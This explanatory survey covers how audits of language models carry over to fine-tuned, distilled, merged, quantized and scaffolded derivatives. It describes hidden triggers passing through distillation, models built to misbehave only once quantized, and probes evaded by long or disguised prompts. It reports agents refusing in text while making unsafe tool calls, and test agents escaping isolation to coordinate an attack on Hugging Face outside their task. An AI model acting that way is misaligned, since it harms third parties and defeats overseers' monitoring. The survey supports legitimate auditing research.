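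Overall, the two approaches were about equally accurate, but the language model's claims were easier to use. For the model that gave risky financial advice, the language model reported advice that was "unethical, dangerous, or harmful", while the feature-based approach reported more connecting words in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. Only the language model reported that the fine-tuned model's average answer had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

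Given this result, a method that trains a dictionary for each derivative should at least find something that a reader of the answers would miss. The result doesn't show that crosscoders are unnecessary, because the sparse autoencoder in this study processed the models' answers rather than their activations and so had no information that the language model lacked.

Another test case suggests what that might be. Researchers had fine-tuned a Gemma model to assume the user was a woman. Neither approach found this, because the model never stated the assumption in its answers to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues think a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found it, though they did not try one.

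### Models with different ancestors

If the phone company moves from Llama to Qwen, the engineer can't subtract one model's activations from the other's, because Qwen is not a modified version of Llama. A crosscoder can still compare them, because it gives each feature a separate direction in each model. But an ordinary crosscoder rarely learns a feature that belongs to only one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had Qwen directions about an eighth as long as their Llama directions.

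They therefore built the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, whose dictionary has three parts: features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features $S$. Leaving out constants and a small auxiliary term, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\|h^{A} - \sum_{j \in A \cup S} f_j\, d_j^{A}\Big\|^2 + \Big\|h^{B} - \sum_{j \in B \cup S} f_j\, d_j^{B}\Big\|^2$$

An A-only feature has no direction in model B, so errors in rebuilding B's activations can't make it become shared. Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, about 102 of them exclusive to one of the two simulated models. The design recovered more of these exclusive concepts than ordinary crosscoders did, especially when the dictionary was small, but it usually produced more false positives. Some false positives were shared concepts in the wrong part of the dictionary, and others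 matched no concept.

They also checked that the shared features matched across the two models. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared features closest to it, and combined those features' Qwen directions into a new direction. Steering Qwen with this new direction made it sycophantic in much the same way.

There was no list of correct answers for real models, so the researchers scored how exclusive each feature was to one model by trying to copy it into the other. They fitted a linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate the feature's direction, steered each model with its version of the direction, and had a language model rate how similar the results were. More of the features that the new crosscoder labelled exclusive got the top exclusivity score, meaning that the copy had a completely different effect.

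Researchers found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. In Llama, they found a feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it produced claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. A comparison of two other models revealed a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Amplifying it made the model treat a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as copyrighted.

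Anthropic reports that the Communist Party feature turned up in five out of five runs and the American one in four out of five. This is encouraging, because two dictionaries for the same model can differ a lot. However, the researchers checked these two features because they were striking, so the results don't show how many of the other candidates would reappear. Researchers also decide in advance how many places to reserve for exclusive features. In the Llama and Qwen comparison, they reserved 5% of 131,072 features, or about 6,550. The number of exclusive features therefore doesn't measure how different the models are.

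### Changes the list leaves out

The comparison of two other models also shows the main weakness of studying only the changes. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a Communist Party feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a derivative of Qwen3-8B, by comparing it with GPT-OSS-20B, a model from another family. They did not trace where the feature came from. If an auditor had compared the derivative with its own parent, both would have had the feature, so a list of differences would probably have left it out. An auditor can also compare the derivative with a model from another family, but the list will be much longer.

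Checking the list also takes a long time. At five minutes each, the 3,176 chat-only features in the original Gemma crosscoder would take about 265 hours, and most of that time would go to artefacts. BatchTopK and Latent Scaling reduce the number of false leads. Ranking the features by their effect in steering reduces it further, but the auditor then has to choose which behaviour to measure, which loses part of the advantage of not needing to know what to look for.

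All these methods also need some form of access to both models. The phone company's engineer has the weights of both. A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API can usually compare only the two models' answers, and an auditor who doesn't know the parent model has to identify it first.

### Comparisons of production models

Developers are in the best position to use these tools, because they keep the earlier versions of their models. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 used model diffing to follow how behaviours linked to recognising a test emerged during training. Kocher and colleagues cite the same document for logit diff amplification, a related method that exaggerates the change in output scores while the model writes:

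$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{ft}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{ft}} - \ell_{\text{base}})$$

If fine-tuning raised the probability of a harmful word from 0.01% to 0.1%, setting $\alpha = 1$ raises it roughly tenfold again, to about 1%. A tester then needs about a hundred samples to see the word instead of a thousand. But the text becomes incoherent if $\alpha$ is too high, and Kocher and colleagues point out that some changes are too small to appear before that happens.

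A developer made these comparisons of its own model. Kempf and colleagues made one from outside, using two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite available through its API. The newer preview used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and mathematical notation in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. Google had not documented either change. Kempf and colleagues found no changes relevant to safety, and they say their methods haven't been tested enough to serve as an audit on their own. Outsiders can make such a comparison only while the provider still offers the older version.

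## What passes down through distillation, merging and quantization

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that, through distillation, a student model can acquire a teacher's trait from data that shows no sign of it, and that this happens mainly when the two models come from the same parent. They called the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. An auditor could therefore read a derivative's training data and still miss a trait the model learned from it.

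### Traits carried by lists of numbers

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student. The teacher got a system prompt such as "You love owls" and was then asked to continue a short list of numbers. The researchers discarded every completion that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. The student started from the same weights as the teacher, without the system prompt, and trained on the remaining lists.

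After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher prompted to love cats, a student with the smallest possible adapter (rank 1, so $B$ has one column and $A$ has one row) named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. A fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. Direct questions can miss the trait. Many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

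Besides a teacher that liked cats, Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned one. Its students produced harmful answers even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations, according to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026). The paper includes the caveat that most of its traits, such as favourite animals and trees, are simplistic, according to an English summary from Nature Asia.

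Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried harder ones.

| Trait | What the student trained on | Parent model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French if the prompt has a female name | Number lists | 0% | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Trying to cheat in a chess game | Number lists | 10.9% | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

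(The 0% comes from Feng and colleagues' repeat of that experiment.) The second trait is a harmless stand-in for a hidden trigger. The students never answered in French when the prompt had a male name or no name, so they had learned the condition as well as the behaviour, even though their training data contained no names and no French.

The training setup made transfer to these students easier. In the second and third experiments, they trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the numbers it wrote. In the first and second, the researchers trained only the attention weights, which strengthened the transfer. The trigger also passed through written numbers alone, but that took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the rate reached 17.0% before falling to 8.5% at the last checkpoint. Dubiński and colleagues present their results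 as proof that such transfer is possible and don't claim to know how often it happens in commercial training.

### Why a shared parent matters

A short calculation shows why the student drifts towards the teacher whatever the data is about. Suppose both start from the parent's weights $\theta_P$, and that training has since moved the teacher by a small amount $D$, so that its weights are $\theta_P + D$. Give both models the same input. Let $f$ be the list of outputs and $J$ the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If $D$ is small, the two models' outputs differ by

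$$f(\theta_P + D) - f(\theta_P) \approx JD$$

The student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. At the start, the gradient of half that squared difference is $-J^\top J D$, and a training step moves the weights against the gradient. With step size $\eta$, the student moves by

$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J D$$

To see whether this takes it towards the teacher, multiply the step by $D$:

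$$D \cdot \Delta = \eta\, D^\top J^\top J D = \eta\, \|JD\|^2 \ge 0$$

The squared length of a vector can't be negative, so the student moves at worst at right angles to the teacher's change, never against it.

Suppose a model has two weights and one output, the output's gradient is $J = (1, 2)$, and the teacher's weights differ from the student's by $D = (3, -1)$. The teacher's output is higher by $3 - 2 = 1$, so the student's step is proportional to $(1, 2)$, and its overlap with $D$ is $3 - 2 = 1$. The student's second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the first weight contributes more to the overlap, so the total is positive. If $D$ came from a small training step on some task, such as giving reckless medical advice, any move that overlaps positively with $D$ also makes the student slightly better at that task, even if the input was a list of numbers.

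If the student has a different parent, its outputs depend on its weights through a different matrix $K$. Even if the two models' outputs had been the same before the teacher changed, the student's step would be $\eta K^\top J D$, and its overlap with the teacher's change would no longer be a squared length, so it could be negative. With $K = (-1, 1)$, the overlap in the example is $-4$, so the student moves away from the teacher. Real models from different families usually have different numbers of weights, which leaves the overlap undefined.

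Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, call the single-step version an idealisation, since real teachers and students take thousands of steps and the matrix changes along the way. They argue that part of the guarantee still holds over longer training. They test this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits and has a few spare outputs. The teacher learns to classify the digits, with no training on its spare outputs. The student learns only to match those spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it classifies digits far better than chance. In their experiments, this worked only if both networks started from the same weights.

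The number experiments don't fit the calculation exactly, because a system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) handles this case by letting $D$ be a vector added to the activations instead of a change in the weights. It also uses a language model's next-token probabilities as the outputs, so the step becomes $\eta J^\top \Lambda J D$, where $\Lambda$ depends on those probabilities. The overlap is then $\eta$ times the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, so it can't be negative either.

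A positive overlap can still be very small, and Chen and colleagues found that the first step pointed in a direction quite unlike $D$. Changes that strongly affect the numbers come through quickly and other changes slowly. After $k$ steps, the share of the teacher's vector that the student has recovered in a given direction is

$$1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^k$$

where $\lambda$ measures how strongly that direction affects the number lists. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.01, a hundred steps recover 63% of it, and if $\eta\lambda$ is 0.0001, they recover 1%. With the teacher's full probabilities to learn from, a student recovered most of the vector from only 500 lists. Written numbers are a noisy sample of those probabilities, and the long training that brings out the weak directions also amplifies the noise. On this account, earlier experiments needed tens of thousands of lists mainly to average the noise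 away.

### When the transfer works

Feng and colleagues describe several competing explanations for how the numbers transmit a trait. One is that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain number tokens. In 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the effect to divergence tokens, the rare places where teachers with different traits would have written different numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, report that masking those tokens during training removes the effect.

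In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average shift in activations that the system prompt causes in the teacher and the average shift that fine-tuning causes in the student. The two shifts came to point in similar directions. When they removed this shift from the teacher's activations while it wrote the lists, its students acquired almost nothing.

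This gave them a way to predict from the parent alone which traits would pass. When they steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards each of 16 animals, the results had a correlation of 0.75 with what students of that model acquired. Four animals that steering couldn't bring out, including frogs and rabbits, didn't transfer. But Feng and colleagues later got preferences for frogs and rabbits to transfer strongly in the same model, using rank-1 adapters and a carefully chosen learning rate. So studying the parent may show which traits pass easily, but it can't yet show that any trait is unable to pass.

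Nief and colleagues concluded that trait transfer was a by-product of adapters, because in their tests it was strongest at middling ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues attribute the peak at middling ranks to the use of one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most. The result for full fine-tuning depends on the amount of data, since it also transferred the trait strongly with 500,000 lists. Repeating the same lists did not substitute for adding new ones. High-rank students acquired less of the trait from forty passes over 10,000 lists than from two passes over 25,800.

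Their tuning also favours transfer, because they picked the learning rate at which each student showed the trait most. When they instead picked the rate at which the student best predicted unseen lists, which is closer to what a company would do, cat and dolphin preferences still passed at low ranks, but owl and dog preferences barely did. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) likewise found that teachers with a system prompt passed on a preference to a meaningful degree in only one of four models.

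A trait passed on through distillation may appear only under the system prompt used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. Under that prompt, 97.9% of the student's answers to questions about favourite animals and similar topics mentioned wolves. Under Qwen's default prompt, 0.9% did, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. An auditor who tests a derivative only under other prompts could miss such a trait.

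Traits can still pass between model families. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on a million lists from a Qwen teacher that favoured cats, and it named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. Qwen students trained on the same lists did so 57% to 80% of the time. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on answers from a letter-counting Qwen teacher, the student scored 9.5%, barely above the control's 9.3%. Traits pass between families more easily through ordinary prose, probably because it contains faint clues. In one filtered dataset from a teacher that favoured Catholicism, about one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence".

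Suppose the phone company's engineer has too few support conversations and asks another derivative of the same chat model to write more. She trains a small adapter on them, the setting where traits pass most easily. If the other derivative is misaligned, reading the conversations may not reveal it. She would lower the risk by using a model from a different family to write them, though the adapter could still pick up traits that show in the text. By the same reasoning, hidden traits should be less likely to pass to DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, because its teacher came from another family.

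### What distillation changes inside the student

Blank and colleagues' result is fairly good news for auditing tools. The trait was a single direction in the activations, with the same meaning in the parent, the teacher and the student, so a probe built on the parent could detect it in any of them. Tools that compare models can already reveal a preference for cats that a model learned from numbers. The shared parent makes the probe reusable, but it also let the trait pass from teacher to student.

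The single direction doesn't explain everything the student acquires. Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on letter counting. At its best, it raised the parent's accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8%, well short of the student's 59.8%. The vector and the teacher were both trained on counts up to ten. On counts from 11 to 15, the student got 11.1% right and the steered parent got none. When a student acquires a skill, an auditor who looks for one new direction will probably find only part of it.

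Distillation on reasoning text also seems to add directions to the student. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) used a crosscoder and found features for self-reflection and for checking a calculation. The distilled models had their own reasoning directions, which could push them into overthinking or into short, incisive answers. The number of new directions is uncertain because crosscoders can make shared features look exclusive to one model, as the Gemma comparison showed. But added directions would fit the results of Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids, which recovered far less of the gain from distillation than of the gain from reinforcement learning. A dictionary made for the parent is more likely to miss something in a distilled reasoning model than in a student that has picked up a preference.

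### Merging

Merging passes on weights directly, so it needs no hidden signal. In 2024 Hasan Hammoud and colleagues showed that popular merging methods spread misalignment along with the skills that people merge models to combine. Suppose someone averages $n$ models fine-tuned from one parent, and that fine-tuning moved model $i$ by $u_i$. The merged weights are

$$\theta_M = \theta_P + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

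When four models with the same parent are merged by averaging their weights, a change made in only one of them is reduced to a quarter of its strength. That may be too weak to show, or it may still be enough for a hidden trigger to work. The merged model inherits the parent's traits in full because all four models share them. Averaging therefore gives some protection against a flaw in one of the models, but none against a flaw in their parent.

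By the same formula, if the updates are equally long and nearly perpendicular, which the *Witness Overlap* data suggest is common, their average is shorter than each of them by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. A merge of four fine-tunes is then about half as far from the parent as each fine-tune is, so the parent's dictionary should work about as well on the merge as on the fine-tunes. Nobody seems to have tested this on a large scale.

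Some developers merge a chat model with its base model, which can make its stated confidence more accurate. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured how this affects safety in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using blends from 10% to 90%. Scores on a toxic-text test fell as the base model's share rose, then levelled off around the base model's own score of roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on a hazardous-knowledge test hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen.

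The paper calls the base model a "Safety Floor", arguing that a blend adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. That holds for knowledge, which the blends did not increase. It is less convincing for ease of use, because a blend could keep much of the chat model's skill at following instructions while losing some of its refusals, whereas a base model that only continues text is harder to use. The argument also doesn't help a company that chose the chat model for its safety results and then blended it.

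A toxicity filter may not catch the damage that merging does to a model's safety. *AlignMerge* (2025) found that simple averaging produced a small set of bad answers to harmful and dual-use prompts. Many scored too low for a toxicity classifier to block, but other measures showed that they had drifted from the answers of the safety-trained model used in the merge. Newer methods try to prevent this by merging only some layers or by limiting how far the merged model can move from the safety-trained one. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still treats preserving safety as an open problem for medical models, and warns that the arithmetic that adds safety training to a model can also remove it.

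### Quantization

A quantized copy seems the safest derivative to trust, since it involves no new data and no training. But rounding moves the weights a long way. Suppose a matrix's weights have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the software spaces sixteen allowed values evenly between $-3\sigma$ and $3\sigma$. The values are $0.4\sigma$ apart. A rounding error is then equally likely to be anything up to $0.2\sigma$ in either direction, and its typical size is

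$$\frac{0.4\,\sigma}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.115\,\sigma$$

The 4-bit copy is about 11.5% away from the original, near the top of the range Wang measured for instruction training. At 8 bits, the same calculation gives about 0.7%. Real software stays closer to the original at 4 bits because it sets the quantization range separately for small groups of weights.

Rounding a model's weights usually changes its behaviour much less than training that moves them equally far. Training shifts thousands of weights in a coordinated way, while rounding errors are nearly independent and partly cancel. If an output adds up 4,096 terms of similar size, errors that all shift it in the same direction add up to 64 times as much as independent ones. The parent's dictionary and probes should therefore mostly still work on the compressed copy, and the engineer can check by running the copy's activations through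 the dictionary and measuring the unexplained variance, as for a fine-tune.

Quantization can change a model's safety scores because a small rounding error can reverse a close decision about whether to refuse a request. Junyuan Hong and colleagues reported in 2024 that 4-bit copies largely kept their originals' scores on a set of trustworthiness tests, and that moderate quantization improved some scores for ethics and fairness, but that 3-bit copies did significantly worse. An average score can stay the same even if a model's answers to a particular kind of request change. Someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision but differently once quantized.

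If the phone company will run a 4-bit copy on its own servers, the engineer should repeat the safety tests on that copy. She should give the original and the copy the same prompts, with randomness turned off, and read the answers that differ. If the copy came from an intermediary, she could also quantize the developer's original herself with the same software and settings and compare the two files. Any difference she can't explain is a reason not to rely on tests of the original.

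## Prompts, tools and agent software around unchanged weights

Many deployed systems leave the parent's weights unchanged. Suppose the phone company's engineer skips the adapter and instead writes a system prompt for the downloaded chat model and connects it to the billing records. Her network is identical to the one researchers studied, but they studied it mostly on web pages and short questions, while her assistant will read her system prompt and billing records.

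### What a prompt changes inside the model

A system prompt, a retrieved document, a saved note and the result of a tool call all enter the network as tokens. The model computes the activation at token $t$ from every token so far:

$$h_t = F_\theta(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

The weights, the attention heads and the feature directions in a dictionary stay fixed when the prompt changes. The activations change because attention heads carry information forward from earlier tokens. The word "charge" will probably activate features for fees after a system prompt about phone bills, and features for electricity after a page about batteries.

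A scaffold chooses which tokens the model sees and what happens to its output. It can drop old messages, replace them with a summary, or run a command that the model writes. None of this alters $F_\theta$, so the model gives the same probabilities whenever it reads the same tokens. If a finding about the model fails under a new prompt or scaffold, it was never true of all inputs, and researchers had checked it on some and assumed it held for the rest. The risk is considerable, since in Galichin and colleagues' tests, changing the text degraded a dictionary more than changing the weights did.

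### Probes on longer and differently worded inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on attack requests hidden in prompts filled with computer code, some nearly a million tokens long. The simplest probe missed 13.7% of attack requests in short prompts and 99.1% in long ones. A probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily missed 10.0% and 87.9%.

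The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Suppose a probe scores each token in a prompt and raises an alarm if the average is above 0. If the 50 tokens of an attack score 5 each and every other token scores −1, the average in a 200-token prompt is 0.5, and the probe catches the attack. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses it.

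A variant of the same probe keeps a running average that favours recent tokens and reports its highest value. It missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, so the direction $w$ still responded to them and the original probe's averaging had hidden the response. But the variant raised false alarms on 13.6% of long harmless prompts, up from 0.5%. A long prompt gives a probe more chances to raise a false alarm. If each stretch of ten tokens independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 9% chance of at least one.

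Kramár and colleagues fixed most of this problem with a probe that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and outputs the highest average. Although they trained it on short prompts alone, it missed only 3.0% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts. It did worse on other changes in form, missing 26% of attacks that built up over several messages and 42% of those that another model had disguised as stories.

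Small changes of style can also break a probe. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that deception probes trained only on neutrally worded examples failed under trivial changes to the text. Adding training examples in four other styles was enough for the probes to work on styles they had not seen. The probes also detected instructions to deceive whether or not the model followed them, so an auditor who labelled such a probe "lying" would be wrong about what it measures.

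### Directions that reverse during a conversation

In the cyberattack case, the signal was still there and the probe read it badly. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found cases where the signal itself reversed. They used yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and trained a classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to separate true answers from false ones. With $\phi(q,a)$ as the classifier's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, they measured

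$$\text{margin} = \sum_{i} \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the true answer and $a_i^{-}$ the false one. A negative margin means that the classifier ranks the false answers as the truer ones.

In a warm-up test, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few reversed answers to imitate, and the margin turned negative. The classifier might have learned only which answer the model was expected to give, so the researchers included opposite-day examples in its training for the main experiments. They then replayed two conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the assistant praises the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation.

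Another model had written the lines in both conversations, so the reversal did not require Gemma to produce the claims itself. A clearly labelled science-fiction story had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be playing a role that the conversation suggests, and that the direction then tracks what is true for that role.

Du, Li and colleagues found that a truth direction survived chat training, but they tested it on isolated statements, which resemble the general questions that stayed stable in Lampinen and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and classifiers, so the comparison is loose. Still, a direction that carries over from a base model to its chat version may reverse within a single chat. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along one direction had very different effects at different points in a conversation, and they warn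 that sparse autoencoders depend on a feature keeping its meaning throughout the conversation.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured a broader kind of drift. They prompted three chat models to play 275 characters, such as a poet, a consultant and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each character. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the model's ordinary answers, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A high position on this axis means the model is in its usual helpful character.

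The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their usual character in coding and writing sessions, but drifted away from it in therapy-like talks and discussions of their own nature. Their position depended mostly on the user's latest message, which predicted 53–77% of the variation. Their position after one turn also correlated with the rate of harmful answers on the next, at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for about 15–27% of the variation in that rate.

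The phone company's assistant will mostly get bounded, practical questions, the kind that kept the models in character. A customer who breaks down over a debt may cause the assistant to slip out of character, and a safety test made of single questions about bills wouldn't detect that.

The axis can also serve as a repair. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position $\tau$ and corrected any activation that fell below it:

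$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

If $v$ has length 1, $\tau$ is 5 and an activation's position is 3, the formula adds $2v$, which raises the position to 5. Activations above 5 stay the same. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, this adjustment cut harmful answers to prompts that exploit role-play by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Researchers need to find the axis only once for each parent, and every system built on its unchanged weights could use it.

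### Bad examples in the prompt

In 2025 Nikita Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in the prompt can cause emergent misalignment with no change to the weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, asked which property of the prompt is responsible. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview sets of eight reckless answers about money or extreme sports, presenting the same words either as the assistant's earlier replies, in a pattern for the model to continue, or as excerpts from documents.

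On 64 questions, most of them about other subjects, the model gave misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often after the replies than after the documents, which had almost no effect. In a separate test, an instruction to continue the style of the material raised the rate of misaligned answers after the documents from 0% to 68%. The same instruction had no such effect with sensible advice of matching length, so both bad content and a cue to imitate it were necessary.

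Gemini followed the invitation whether or not the bad answers arrived as tool results. Grok 4.1 was also susceptible, but it mostly ignored the invitation when they arrived that way. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. A system message marking the material as untrusted evidence cut Gemini's rate from 40–56% to zero in all four tests, each with 105 answers.

These findings are about behaviour. Liu and colleagues looked for the internal cause with a steering experiment and report a negative result, so we can't assume that the toxic persona feature found in fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o is also at work here. For the phone company's engineer, the practical difference is whether the prompt presents old support conversations as examples to imitate or as records to consult. An audit of the unprompted model would not cover either case.

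### Two scores for one model on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the model's best score as 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The two best scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap remains when the setting is the same.

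| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was a company's claim about its own product, but ARC Prize's later test of Astra makes it more believable. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's score on that harness is 62.7%.

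Both of Astra's scores are valid, but each measures the weights and a harness together. This matters most for findings that a model *can't* do something. A researcher who tested Astra only in the Standard harness would have underestimated what the same weights could do with better memory, which a customer could add without retraining the model.

### The same model as chatbot and agent

Most safety testing checks whether a model declines a harmful request in words, but an agent can also cause harm through the tools it uses. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first as plain chat and then with tools such as one that retrieves patient records. They used fixed rules to classify tool calls as unsafe, for example when a call lacked a required approval. They then counted how many of the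 requests each model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call once it had tools. The last column of the table gives the same figure when the system prompt stressed safety.

| Model | Refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | With a safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
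| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Command R looks safest partly because it called tools on only 11% of the harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe. The requests in the condition with tools also named the tools explicitly, so some of the gap between the two conditions may come from this difference in wording.

Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested two models with and without tools in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios, using identical prompts and rules. Both models always obeyed the rules in text but broke them in up to 85% of cases when they had tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that all six of its models sometimes refused a request in text while carrying it out with a tool call in the same response, and 219 such cases remained under system prompts that stressed safety.

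Gupta and colleagues also used the chat prompts to compute a refusal direction in each model's activations, then measured its strength as the model began its response. The direction was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and weakness predicted an unsafe call in all five (AUROC 0.76–0.86). When they restored the direction to its strength in chat, between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls disappeared, depending on the model, but in most models fewer than half did. Where an unsafe call disappeared, the model usually made no call instead of a safer one.

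The direction is therefore a reasonable warning signal but a poor means of control. It may also be a flawed measure of refusal, because removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse *more* often, when removing a refusal direction should have the opposite effect. Only Command R's direction passed a standard check from earlier research on refusal. A better direction might explain more of the gap.

The software and prompts around a model can make it more or less safe. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested several GPT models in five harnesses for scientific work and found that some harnesses raised the rate of harmful compliance, while others left it unchanged or lowered it. Under an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request until it succeeds, GPT-5.5 complied with 2% of harmful requests on its own and 38–60% inside an agent harness. *Mind the GAP* found that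 changing only the wording of the system prompt shifted the share of safe tool calls by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is hard to tell which part of a scaffold causes a measured effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares six models answering directly and through three scaffolds. It notes that each scaffold has its own internal prompts, so an effect can be attributed only to the scaffold as a whole. An engineer who swaps one component can't assume that the effect will stay the same.

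### Groups of agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on a security benchmark. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some ran experiments that risked their own task to gain information for the others.

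Part of this could in principle be detected inside a single agent. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, and they joined anyway. A probe for that recognition, run on every agent, might have raised hundreds of alarms, but nobody has tested this. The investigators worked from messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model involved, according to a passage of the report quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the investigation.

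The division of labour is harder to find in any one network. One agent handed out many of the assignments, and 9 of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work from it, directly or through others. The record of who was doing what was on the message board, outside every agent's activations. The agents also did not all share the same weights. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an unreleased model.

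A simplified calculation, which is not METR's, shows why studying one agent may not be enough. Suppose each agent that joins a project persuades $r$ others to join on average. If $r$ is 0.9, a project that starts with one agent reaches an average total of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. If $r$ is 1.1, the project can keep growing until there are no more agents to recruit. The two kinds of agent would look almost the same when tested individually, but the second could form a group of hundreds instead of about ten.

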